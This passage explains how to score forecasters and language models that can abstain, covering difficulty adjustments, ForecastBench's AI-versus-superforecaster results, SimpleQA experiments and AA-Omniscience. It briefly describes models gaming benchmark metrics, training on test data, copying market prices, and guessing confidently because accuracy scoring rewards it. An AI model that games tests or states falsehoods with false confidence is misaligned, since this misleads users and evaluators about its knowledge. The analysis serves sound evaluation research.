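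If participants do take such suspicions into account, their wagers can show where they think they have an advantage. Under the rule of Lambert and colleagues, however, someone who expects to beat the average should wager as much as she can, and someone who expects to fall short should wager nothing. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, get more informative wagers with two changes. They compare each participant only with the others, and they charge a fee proportional to the square of the wager. If the fee is c times the squared wager, the best wager is

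expected advantage / 2c

and zero if she expects no advantage. With c = 0.1, a participant who expects to beat the others by 0.04 should wager 0.2, and one who expects to beat them by 0.02 should wager half as much.

Luo and colleagues tested this on four open-weight language models with seven to nine billion parameters, two of them specialised in medicine. They left the models unchanged and trained a small network for each one to choose its wagers. When they weighted the models' forecasts by these wagers, the combined forecasts were about as good as those from methods that control all the models centrally. In an extreme case, weaker models could learn to stop wagering, leaving only one dominant model. The researchers expect changes in the models and questions to prevent this in practice.

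Algorithms that combine many forecasters can also let them abstain without any betting. In *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, Freund, Schapire and colleagues call a forecaster that sometimes abstains a "specialist". It is "awake" when it predicts and "asleep" otherwise. For example, an algorithm that sorts news articles by topic could have a specialist for each word, which predicts only when that word appears in the article.

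Suppose three specialists have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The third is asleep, and the first two forecast 80% and 40%. The algorithm averages these two forecasts by weight and gets (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4)/0.8, or 65%. If the event happens, it multiplies each awake specialist's weight by that specialist's forecast divided by 65%. The weights become 0.615 and 0.185, which still add up to 0.8, and the sleeping specialist keeps its 0.2.

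The sleeping specialist's weight would also have stayed the same if it had forecast 65%, as the algorithm did. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) calls filling in the combined forecast for a sleeping specialist the "abstention trick" and credits it to Chernov and Vovk. The trick lets people use algorithms designed for forecasters who always answer. In *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009), an awake expert similarly gains weight by beating the combined forecast and loses weight by doing worse. These algorithms use the same baseline as Sempere and Lawsen's proposal, in which anyone who hasn't answered gets the crowd's forecast.

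Sometimes the organiser decides which forecasters take part. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) describes a system that uses specialised weather forecasters only in conditions where they should perform well.

### What a ranking loses

Filling in the crowd's score works well for combining forecasts, because a forecaster who stays silent has no influence on the result, but less well for judging people. Suppose a specialist in Korean politics answers 10 questions out of 100 and beats the others by 30 points on each. A generalist answers all 100 and beats them by 2 points on average. The specialist has the higher total, 300 points to 200, and a much higher average.

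If the specialist would have lost to the others by 10 points on each of the remaining 90 questions, answering them all would have brought the total down to −600. This doesn't matter to a newspaper looking for a forecast about Korea, since it can ask someone else about the rest. But an employer who wants to hire one person to forecast whatever comes up needs to know how the specialist would have done on the other 90 questions, and can't learn that from the zeros. Freund and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. Researchers usually compare an algorithm of this kind with the single best forecaster, but that comparison doesn't make sense when no forecaster answers every question, so they compared theirs with the best fixed mixture of specialists.

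Relative scores also depend on who else answers. On either question in the first table, Karl would expect a relative score of +0.03 against Lena alone and −0.01 against Nadia alone. He could therefore raise his relative score by avoiding questions that attract strong forecasters, even if he forecast equally well on every question. Subtracting the others' average corrects for a question's difficulty but not for the other forecasters' ability, which is one reason to use statistical models that estimate difficulty and ability together.

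Luck also makes scores harder to interpret when people answer only a few questions. In *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, a user of Good Judgment Open reports finishing anywhere from the top 0.1% to around the 60th percentile, depending on the set of questions. In the best set, the user's forecasts were closer to the outcome than the crowd's on all of about a dozen questions, often at around 20% when the crowd said 40%. If twelve independent events each had a 20% chance of happening, the chance that none would happen was only about 7%. The user adds that a total score relative to the crowd, like other totals, partly measures how active a forecaster is.

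Sempere and Lawsen's simplest remedy is to make everyone answer every question. That is reasonable for a contest with 50 questions, but volunteers on a platform with hundreds of open questions would probably leave or answer most of them carelessly.

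## Can question difficulty be estimated and removed?

An analyst can estimate how hard each question was from the scores of the people who answered it, and then adjust each forecaster's average score for difficulty. This removes most of the advantage of choosing questions that are easy for everyone, but not the advantage of choosing questions that are easy only for oneself. The adjustment becomes unreliable when forecasters have few questions in common.

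Suppose Nadia gets a Brier score of 0.04 on one question and 0.30 on another, while Karl answers only the first and gets 0.06. Nadia does better by 0.02 on the question they both answered, but her average of 0.17 looks much worse than Karl's 0.06.

The simplest difficulty adjustment assumes that

score = forecaster effect + question effect + noise

Lower Brier scores are better, so hard questions and poor forecasters have high effects. The analyst looks for the effects that fit all the scores most closely. Statisticians call this a two-way fixed-effects model. In this example, it fits the three scores exactly if Karl's effect is 0.02 higher than Nadia's and the second question's effect is 0.26 higher than the first's. Karl's predicted score on the second question is therefore 0.32. His average over both questions would have been 0.19, which is 0.02 worse than Nadia's.

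Nadia's score of 0.30 does not affect this comparison. Nobody else answered the second question, so the model attributes her whole result to its difficulty, and she would get no credit for an excellent forecast on it either.

With relative scores, Karl could raise his score by competing against Lena, a weaker forecaster, instead of Nadia. A fixed-effects model estimates all three forecasters' effects together, so if Nadia and Lena have answered enough other questions, Karl no longer benefits from picking weaker opponents.

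### Forecasters with no questions in common

The model also allows indirect comparisons between people. If Nadia beats Karl by 0.02 on the questions they share, and Karl beats Lena by 0.03 on a different set, Nadia's estimated lead over Lena is 0.05. Each step adds uncertainty. If every direct comparison has a standard error of 0.01 and the errors are independent, the standard error is 0.014 for a comparison through one intermediary and 0.022 for a chain of five comparisons.

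Without such a chain, the analyst can't tell whether a difference in scores between groups comes from the forecasters or the questions. Suppose one group of people answers only questions about Europe and another answers only questions about Asia. The analyst could lower the effect of every forecaster in the Europe group by 0.1 and raise the effect of every European question by 0.1, and the model would fit exactly as well as before.

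The model also assumes that a forecaster's advantage is the same on every question. This is exactly true of Karl when all his forecasts are 10 percentage points too high, because the error worsens his score by 0.01 on every question. It is not true of the specialist in Korean politics, who would have lost to the others outside that subject. A fixed-effects model fitted only to the specialist's 10 answers predicts a 30-point lead on all 100 questions, but the specialist would have trailed by an average of 6 points.

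Bennett's quiz experiment suggests that this matters in practice. When every question counted equally, the choosers kept 12 points of their 19-point lead. A difficulty adjustment works in much the same way, so it would probably also have left most of the lead.

### Item response models

Educational testers use item response models to compare students who took different versions of an exam. These models estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. In the simplest, the Rasch model, the log-odds of a correct answer equal ability minus difficulty. A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right, and one whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance.

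Many of these models also estimate a question's discrimination, or how well it separates strong forecasters from weak ones. A question about a surprise resignation, for example, may be difficult but have low discrimination because everyone does badly on it.

Merkle and colleagues adapted this approach to probabilities in their study of the Good Judgment Project. They took the probability each person gave to the outcome that occurred and converted it to an unbounded scale, on which 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. Their model is

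converted forecast = easiness + discrimination × ability + noise

Easiness changes as the question approaches its end. With t days left, it equals

b₀ + (b₁ − b₀)e^(−b₂t)

where b₀ is the easiness long before the end, b₁ is the easiness at the end, and b₂ controls how quickly one turns into the other. Suppose these are 0, 1.5 and 0.01. An average forecaster, whose ability is 0, would typically give the correct outcome 71% with 100 days left and 91% with ten days left. Someone who forecasts early is therefore judged against a lower standard. If the question's discrimination is 0.5, a forecaster one standard deviation above average would give 85% with 100 days left. If it is 0.1, she would give only 74%, so her forecast says much less about her ability.

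This model would be a poor basis for prizes, because the converted forecast isn't a proper score. A forecaster whose belief is 80% expects a converted score of 0.50 if she says 80%, and 1.40 if she says 99%. If she knew organisers would rank people by estimated ability, she would have a reason to exaggerate. Bo and colleagues object more generally that an analyst should measure expertise with the same scoring rule that the forecasters were told about.

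They therefore built an item response model around the Brier score. Apart from a constant for each possible score, the probability that a forecaster receives a score of s is proportional to

exp(discrimination × (1 − s) × (ability − difficulty))

A more able forecaster is more likely to get a Brier score near 0, especially on a question with high discrimination. Once the analyst has estimated the questions' properties, the estimate of a forecaster's ability depends on her scores weighted by discrimination. Suppose two forecasters each average 0.20 on two questions, the first with a discrimination of 3 and the second with a discrimination of 1. The forecaster who scores 0.04 on the first question and 0.36 on the second has a weighted average of 0.12, while the one with the opposite scores has 0.28.

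Bo and colleagues rounded every forecast to the nearest of six values (0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%) to keep the calculations manageable. This discards some information, since 71% and 89% both become 80%. Even so, their estimates from the first three years of the Good Judgment Project predicted people's fourth-year Brier scores better than average Brier scores from the same three years did. They also did better than estimates from Merkle and colleagues' model.

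That is good evidence that some questions deserve more weight than others, but weaker evidence that the model can correct for question choice. Bo and colleagues started with the same 241 forecasters as Merkle and colleagues, and those forecasters had little room to choose easy questions.

An item response model can even place people who have no questions in common on one scale, but only with extra assumptions. Bo and colleagues give the example of two financial analysts, one covering car makers and the other telecommunications companies. If no one covers both industries, we can't tell from their errors whether car makers are less predictable or the analysts who follow them are less skilled. To separate the two, the model assumes that both groups come from the same population of forecasters and that the same kind of expertise matters in both industries. If we suspect that the better analysts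 prefer telecommunications, we have no reason to accept the result.

### Comparing two forecasters at a time

An analyst can avoid estimating difficulty by comparing forecasters only on the questions they share. Bo and colleagues point out that the set of questions answered by everyone shrinks as more people join, and may become too small to be useful. Comparing two forecasters at a time avoids this, because each comparison can use all the questions that both of them answered.

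The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions from dozens of research teams, used this method to evaluate forecasts of deaths. Teams joined at different times and didn't all cover the same states and weeks. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored the forecasts with the weighted interval score, a proper score for forecasts expressed as ranges, where lower is better.

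Suppose model A and a simple baseline forecast ten calm weeks and ten surge weeks, while model B forecasts only the calm weeks. Their average penalties are as follows.

| | Calm weeks | Surge weeks | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 80 | 44 |
| Model B | 9 | none | 9 |
| Baseline | 10 | 100 | 55 |

Model B has by far the lowest plain average penalty because it avoided the surge. The Hub's method instead compares each pair of models on only the forecasts that both made, dividing one model's average penalty by the other's. Model A's penalty is 0.89 times model B's and 0.80 times the baseline's, while model B's is 0.90 times the baseline's. The method then takes the geometric mean of each model's ratios with all the models, including itself, and divides it by the baseline's geometric mean. Model A scores 0.80 and model B scores 0.90, so A ranks ahead of B.

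Ratios suit death counts, because a surge tends to multiply everyone's errors, but are less suitable for Brier scores on easy questions. If two people forecast 5% and 10% and the event doesn't happen, the second person's penalty is four times the first's but only 0.0075 larger. Averaging the differences, as the fixed-effects model does, is safer for such questions.

Pairwise comparison still doesn't correct for how the shared questions were selected. If model B's team had submitted forecasts only in weeks when it had unusually good data, every comparison with B would use those weeks, and nobody could calculate from the published forecasts how B would have done in the others.

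### Estimating the answers that are missing

Choe and colleagues treat a system's abstentions as missing data and try to estimate its "counterfactual score", the average score it would have received if it had answered every question.

Suppose three systems take a test of 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. All three know the same things, and if they answered every question, each would get 90 of the easy ones and 50 of the hard ones right, a counterfactual accuracy of 70%. They differ in how they decline hard questions.

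| Which hard questions the system answers | Easy: right/answered | Hard: right/answered | Accuracy when answering | Estimated counterfactual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random 30 | 81/90 | 15/30 | 80% | 70% |
| 30 that it knows it will get right | 81/90 | 30/30 | 92.5% | 95% |
| None | 81/90 | none | 90% | anywhere from 45% to 95% |

The evaluator gets the estimates in the last column by using each answer to also represent the missing answers to similar questions. The first system answered 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones, so she divides its 81 correct easy answers by 0.9 and its 15 correct hard answers by 0.3. This gives 90 and 50, for an estimated total of 140 correct answers out of 200.

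The method fails for the second system because its decision to answer depends on information the evaluator lacks about whether it will succeed. The method uses the system's 30 correct answers to estimate its score on the 70 hard questions it declined, most of which it would have got wrong. The estimate works only if, among questions that look the same to the evaluator, the system's decision to answer is unrelated to how well it would score.

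The third system breaks the other condition, that every question must have some chance of being answered. It always refuses hard questions, so the evaluator has no answers to those questions that it could weight more heavily, and can't tell how many the system would have got right.

The two problems are closely related. Choe and colleagues prove that a system meets the condition about private knowledge whenever the test questions are independent of its training data, because it can't see the correct answers when it decides whether to decline. But their proof assumes that the evaluator takes account of the exact question, not just its difficulty. At that level of detail, the second system always answers some questions and never answers others, so it breaks the second condition instead.

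A system that was trained on the test may have learned which answers are right, in which case even a perfect description of each question wouldn't help. Choe and colleagues suggest keeping test data private. A hospital, for instance, could use its own patients' records.

The evaluator can meet both conditions by requiring answers to a random sample of the questions that a system declines. The second system declined 80 questions and would have got 29 of them right. If the evaluator makes it answer a random 8 of the 80, it should get about 3 right. She counts each of these answers ten times, adds the system's 111 correct voluntary answers, and gets about 140 out of 200, or 70%. The same procedure gives 70% for the third system. Because the sample is random, neither the system's private knowledge nor its refusal rule affects which declined questions are chosen.

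An estimate from eight compulsory answers would typically be wrong by about six percentage points. Requiring answers to half of the declined questions would reduce the error to about two. The compulsory answers also have to count towards the system's score, or whoever runs it has no reason to make them good. Choe and colleagues argue that a policy for safety-critical systems may have to guarantee that every kind of question sometimes gets an answer. A hospital could record such answers without showing them to doctors.

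A forecasting platform could do something similar by ranking people on 20 randomly assigned questions and letting them choose the rest. Volunteers would have less work than if everyone had to answer every question, and no one could improve their rank through their choice of questions. The platform would still have to decide what to do about people who quit after seeing their 20 questions.

All three systems in the table have the same counterfactual score, so a good score doesn't show that a system declines sensibly. The score is most useful to someone who may eventually rely on the hidden answers.

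### ForecastBench

ForecastBench is probably the most prominent ranking that depends on a difficulty adjustment. The original study, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), compared people and language models on the same random subset of 200 questions, so a plain Brier score was enough. But the benchmark issues 500 new questions every two weeks, and the superforecasters have not taken part since July 2024. When the Forecasting Research Institute published new rankings in October 2025, the leading model, GPT-4.5, had answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters. With plain averages, a model could have ranked higher or lower simply because of how predictable events were in the month it was released.

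Half the questions, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The main leaderboard measures the difficulty of these questions by the market's Brier score. If the market price was 70% on the day forecasts were due and the event happened, the market's penalty was 0.09, and the benchmark subtracts 0.09 from every forecaster's penalty on that question.

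According to *The copier line*, the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions gave them an average of 0.0830, compared with 0.1003 for the market. Their adjusted score is therefore −0.0173. The benchmark then adds back the average difficulty of all its market questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026, and converts the result to the Brier Index:

100% × (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) = 75.6%

The other half of the questions, such as whether a measure of expected US inflation would rise over the next year, come from datasets. They have no market price, so the benchmark estimates their difficulty with the two-way fixed-effects model. It compares superforecasters with new models through a chain of older models that answered both sets of questions.

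The chain works only if the older models keep forecasting as well as they did before. Suppose superforecasters scored 0.10 in 2024 and an older model scored 0.12. Two years later the older model scores 0.14 and a new one scores 0.11. The fixed-effects model estimates that the later questions were 0.02 harder and that the new model is 0.01 better than the superforecasters. But if the older model did worse only because its knowledge was out of date, the superforecasters would have scored 0.10 again and beaten the new model by 0.01. ForecastBench limits this problem by leaving models out of the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff.

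The benchmark's organisers tested the adjustment in simulations where they knew each forecaster's true ability. *The copier line* reports that the adjusted rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ones, compared with 0.81 for Metaculus' Peer score and 0.64 for plain Brier scores. So the adjustment is a large improvement, at least for data like the simulated data.

### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

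The leaderboard changed a good deal during 2026. The table shows the Brier Index (higher is better) for superforecasters and the highest-ranked AI system. The March figures come from Kučinskas and colleagues, the April figures from Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, and the August figures from *The copier line*.

| 2026 | Questions | Superforecasters | Best AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
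| March | All | 70.6% | 67.9% |
| April | Market only | 80.3% | 75.8% |
| August | Market only | 75.6% | 76.6% |

Lightning Rod, a company with a system on the leaderboard, reported in *AI reaches human superforecaster range* that the superforecasters still ranked first overall in early July, with 69.3%. Later that month, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best of these systems, from Cassi AI, had also overtaken them on market questions.

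Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. The company objects that the human scores are a snapshot from July 2024, when individuals worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally work in teams, which did better than individuals in randomised trials. Good Judgment also complains that participants had to answer many questions under severe time pressure, and that AI developers have since learned where the dataset questions come from and can train for them.

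A difficulty adjustment is meant to correct for differences between the questions, but it can't show how the same superforecasters would have done with colleagues and more time. Even a perfect adjustment would establish only that AI systems match superforecasters working under the conditions of 2024.

The gaps in ForecastBench's data arise mainly because forecasters took part in different rounds, and the 95% coverage rule leaves models little room to choose easy questions, so in this respect the gaps are fairly harmless. But the superforecasters had no chance to answer the 2026 questions, which breaks Choe and colleagues' second condition. The adjustment therefore assumes that their lead over the market and the older models would have stayed the same. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

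*The copier line* checked part of this assumption with 423,396 forecasts on market questions. The average forecaster did best relative to the market when the market price was near 50% and worst when it was near 0% or 100%. The difference was 0.035, about twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. A forecaster could therefore get a better adjusted score by answering mostly uncertain questions, whereas a plain Brier score rewards answering mostly near-certain ones. Correcting for this pattern changed the superforecasters' adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, because the pattern is weaker among strong forecasters and the superforecasters' mix of questions happened to balance out.

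Some of the movement in the table comes from changes in question difficulty, not in anyone's forecasts. Between April and August, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell by 4.7 points although their adjusted score stayed the same. The average question had become harder, so the benchmark added a larger number back to the adjusted score. This also undermines a comparison Good Judgment made in April, when it converted the indices back to Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059 and concluded that the best AI system's error was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. With August's average difficulty, the same forecasts would have scored about 0.060 and 0.079, making the AI system's error only about a third larger. The gap of 0.02 is meaningful, but the percentage depends on which other questions are in the pool.

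The human record is also short. On their 57 market questions, the superforecasters' lead over the market has a 95% confidence interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. Cassi's lead of 0.0220 is well inside that range, so we can't tell from these data whether Cassi or the superforecasters forecast better. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

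The leaderboard also doesn't show how a system arrived at its forecasts. Participants see a market price from ten days before forecasts are due, and GPT-4.5 mostly copied it. *The copier line* calculates that someone who always submitted this price would have had an index of 70.9% in August. Cassi and the superforecasters both scored about five points higher, so neither got its result just by copying the price it was shown. But a system can also look up newer prices, and the leaderboard wouldn't show this.

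Contests on identical questions need no adjustment for difficulty, and the most recent one produced a result consistent with ForecastBench. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters at Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, which was far from statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) makes the stronger claim that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions.

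AI systems have probably caught up with strong human forecasters on questions like these, and ForecastBench's adjustment is no longer the only evidence for this. It is less clear how they compare with superforecasters working in teams. *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, from Good Judgment, points out that Metaculus' professionals are a different group from superforecasters, and says that no leading AI company has accepted Good Judgment's invitation to a direct contest. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, in which people and current models would again answer some of the same questions.

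## How should a model that may decline be measured?

Evaluators should report how often a model is right, how often it is wrong and how often it declines, because any single number calculated from these rates can mislead. ForecastBench largely avoids the problem by requiring models to answer at least 95% of its questions. But someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose may prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer, so tests of factual knowledge usually let models decline.

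### Six numbers from three counts

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions published by OpenAI. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues used it to compare two of the company's models. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% of the questions right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%.

The table shows the measures that evaluators most often calculate from such counts. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis uses this definition in its rankings.

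| Measure | Calculation | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Declining everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right / all questions | 22% | 24% | 0% |
| Accuracy when answering | right / (right + wrong) | 46% | 24% | none |
| Error rate | wrong / all questions | 26% | 75% | 0% |
| Net score, penalty of 1 | right − wrong | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| Net score, penalty of 3 | right − 3 × wrong | −56 | −201 | 0 |
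| Hallucination rate | wrong / (wrong + declined) | 33% | 99% | 0% |

o4-mini is slightly ahead on accuracy but far behind on every other measure. Its net score is higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.04, so it is the better choice only for someone who hardly minds wrong answers. With a penalty of 1 or 3, a model that declined every question would score higher than both models.

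Most of these measures are easy to game. A model can maximise its accuracy by always guessing, since a wrong answer scores no worse than declining. It can get 100% accuracy when answering if it answers only one question that it is sure of. It can get an error rate of zero by declining every question.

Declining everything also gives a hallucination rate of zero, and the rate can rise when a model learns more. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 50. Its hallucination rate is 10 wrong answers out of the 60 questions it didn't get right, or 17%. If it then learns the answers to 40 of the questions it used to decline, the rate rises to 10/20, or 50%, although the model makes no new mistakes. Replacing a declined answer with a correct one raises the rate of any model that has made a mistake.

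The net score is harder to game, because a model does best by answering whenever its chance of being right exceeds the answer threshold derived earlier. But the score depends on a penalty that someone still has to choose.

### Comparing models at the same coverage

The gap between 46% and 24% accuracy when answering is partly because the first model answered only about half the questions, while the second answered nearly all of them. A risk-coverage curve compares models at equal coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered. The evaluator gets an answer and a confidence level for every question, sorts the answers from most to least confident, and calculates the error rate (the "risk") among the most confident 10%, the most confident 20%, and so on.

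The model in the earlier example has chances of 95%, 90%, 80%, 55% and 35% of getting five questions right, and we assume its confidence ranks them in that order. A second model has a 78% chance on each question, so its confidence can't help to choose between the questions.

| Coverage | Error rate of the first model | Error rate of the second model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 22% |
| 40% | 7.5% | 22% |
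| 60% | 11.7% | 22% |
| 80% | 20% | 22% |
| 100% | 29% | 22% |

Evaluators often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the average error rate across all levels of coverage. The first model averages 14.6%, much lower than the second. But if users need at least 80% of their questions answered, only the last two rows matter, and there the first model averages 24.5%, which is higher than the second. The evaluator therefore has to choose a range of coverage, and this choice can change which model ranks first.

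The full area also depends heavily on a few very confident answers. If a model gets one of 100 questions wrong, the mistake adds 5.2 percentage points to the area when it was the model's most confident answer, but only 0.01 points when it was the least confident.

The curve depends only on the order of the confidence levels. A model that gives 60% for its surest answer and 51% for its least sure one can have the same curve as a model that gives 99% and 10%. A good curve therefore shows that a suitable cutoff exists, but not that the model would choose it when deciding whether to decline.

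Many tests don't provide a confidence ranking. If a model only answers or says "I don't know", the evaluator gets one point instead of a curve. To get more points, she can ask for a probability with each answer, or ask each question several times and see how often the answers agree. She can also announce different penalties for wrong answers and record how often the model declines under each one.

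### Why accuracy rewards guessing

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that ordinary test scores help to explain why models state falsehoods with confidence. Accuracy is a net score with zero penalty for wrong answers, so even guessing someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than declining.

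This matters because developers use test scores to choose their training data, methods and models. A technique that makes a model decline more often may prevent many errors, but it will usually also prevent a few correct answers, and so appear to make the model worse.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for declining. The exception, WildBench, uses AI graders to mark replies to real user requests out of 10. Even there, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

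The problem will persist even as models become more knowledgeable, because some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach it to decline those questions, but only if its developers keep the improvement even though it lowers accuracy.

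Their remedy, described earlier, is to state the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an "open rubric". If there is no penalty, the instructions tell the model to make its best guess.

### The experiment with four models

To test the idea, Kalai and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026. They compared each model's ordinary answers with those it gave after a consistency check, in which it answered the question twice and judged whether its answers agreed. If they agreed, the model gave the first answer. Otherwise, it declined.

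The table shows scores in points per 100 questions. Each cell lists the score without the check, then the score with it. The net scores use a penalty of 1.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Net score, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
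| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy (first column), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it also prevented many errors. Grok 4's wrong answers, calculated by subtracting its net score from its accuracy, fell from about 47% of the questions to about 15%.

In the second column, the check improves every score even though the instructions did not mention the penalty. Penalising errors is therefore enough to make the check worth adopting. Stating the penalty helps separately, because the models adjust to it. Without the check, Grok 4's net score rose from 2 to 22 once the instructions explained the scoring.

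The third column doesn't show that a model can decline without losing accuracy. Declining was pointless when errors carried no penalty, so the researchers replaced the check with a prompt asking the model to pick the better of its two answers. The small gains show only that a second attempt helps a model guess.

Claude Opus 4.5's results also show how much accuracy depends on whether a model guesses. It scored 12 points below GPT-5 under ordinary instructions, but only 4 points below when both were told to guess. Its score under ordinary instructions understated its knowledge, as Jonas's score did in the exam example.

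Kalai and colleagues also tried penalties of 3 and 9. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at both penalties, so they would have done better by declining every question. They were overconfident even though they had been given the scoring rule.

The researchers warn that this was not a controlled comparison of the four models, because they used default settings and did not adjust for cost. The check also takes more computation, because it needs three responses from the model instead of one.

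A smaller experiment helps explain the original comparison between the two OpenAI models. Kalai and colleagues reran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA, first with ordinary instructions and then with instructions to guess.

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, ordinary | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
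| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When both models guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so o4-mini's lead under ordinary instructions came from guessing more and not from knowing more.

The results also suggest that GPT-5-mini was good at choosing what to decline. It got 43% of its voluntary answers right. When told to guess, it answered a further 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed about as good as before, it got only about 9% of the extra questions right. Telling the model to guess directly measures the counterfactual score discussed earlier, since the evaluator sees nearly all of the missing answers.

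### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience is the most prominent ranking that penalises wrong answers. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Jackson and colleagues used an automated system built on GPT-5 to write the questions from authoritative sources, and kept those that were difficult for leading models. Models answer without searching the web. The instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but don't state the penalty.

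The score is

100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

so it runs from −100 to 100, and declining counts as zero. Answers that are nearly right but not precise enough also count as zero. For instance, one question asks for the energy content of a fuel to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8. "25" earns nothing but loses nothing.

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

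Scores have improved quickly. Artificial Analysis later recorded a top score of 44 on the original questions, for GPT-6 Astra. In October 2026 the company launched version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and leaves out many that had become too easy. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Most models score lower on the new version because it is harder, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

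The table gives rough estimates of how often six models were wrong and how often they declined, calculated from their published accuracy, hallucination rates and net scores. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro, which led the ranking in between, come from VentureBeat.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 5 |
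| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 54% | 41% | 5% | 88% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Several of the most accurate models seldom declined. Gemini 3 Pro had by far the best accuracy of the first four, but when it didn't answer correctly, it nearly always gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on version 1.1 and answers about 90% of the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon gets fewer right but makes less than a quarter as many mistakes.

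Which of those two models is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable 5.1 has the higher net score if the penalty is less than about half the credit for a right answer, and Carbon does if it is more. Jackson and colleagues have suggested that a future version might use a penalty of 0.5 instead of 1, to make declining everything less attractive. On these figures, that would give the two models almost equal net scores.

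The hallucination rate is much less informative on its own. On an earlier leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, 1%, presumably because it declined nearly every question. On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but it isn't among the top three on net score, so it must have got fewer than half the questions right.

### Two parts of a larger index

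Artificial Analysis also includes AA-Omniscience in its overall Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. This partly addresses a complaint by Kalai and colleagues, who say that tests for hallucination rarely appear on the main leaderboards. The index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate, instead of using the net score.

Combining the two numbers in this way can reward a model for withholding correct answers. The problem was worse in version 4 of the index, which gave both numbers the same weight, as VentureBeat reported. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy of 54% and non-hallucination rate of 12% added up to 66. If it had declined 10 of the 54 questions in every hundred that it got right, its accuracy would have fallen to 44%, but its non-hallucination rate would have risen to about 27%, for a total of about 71, five points higher.

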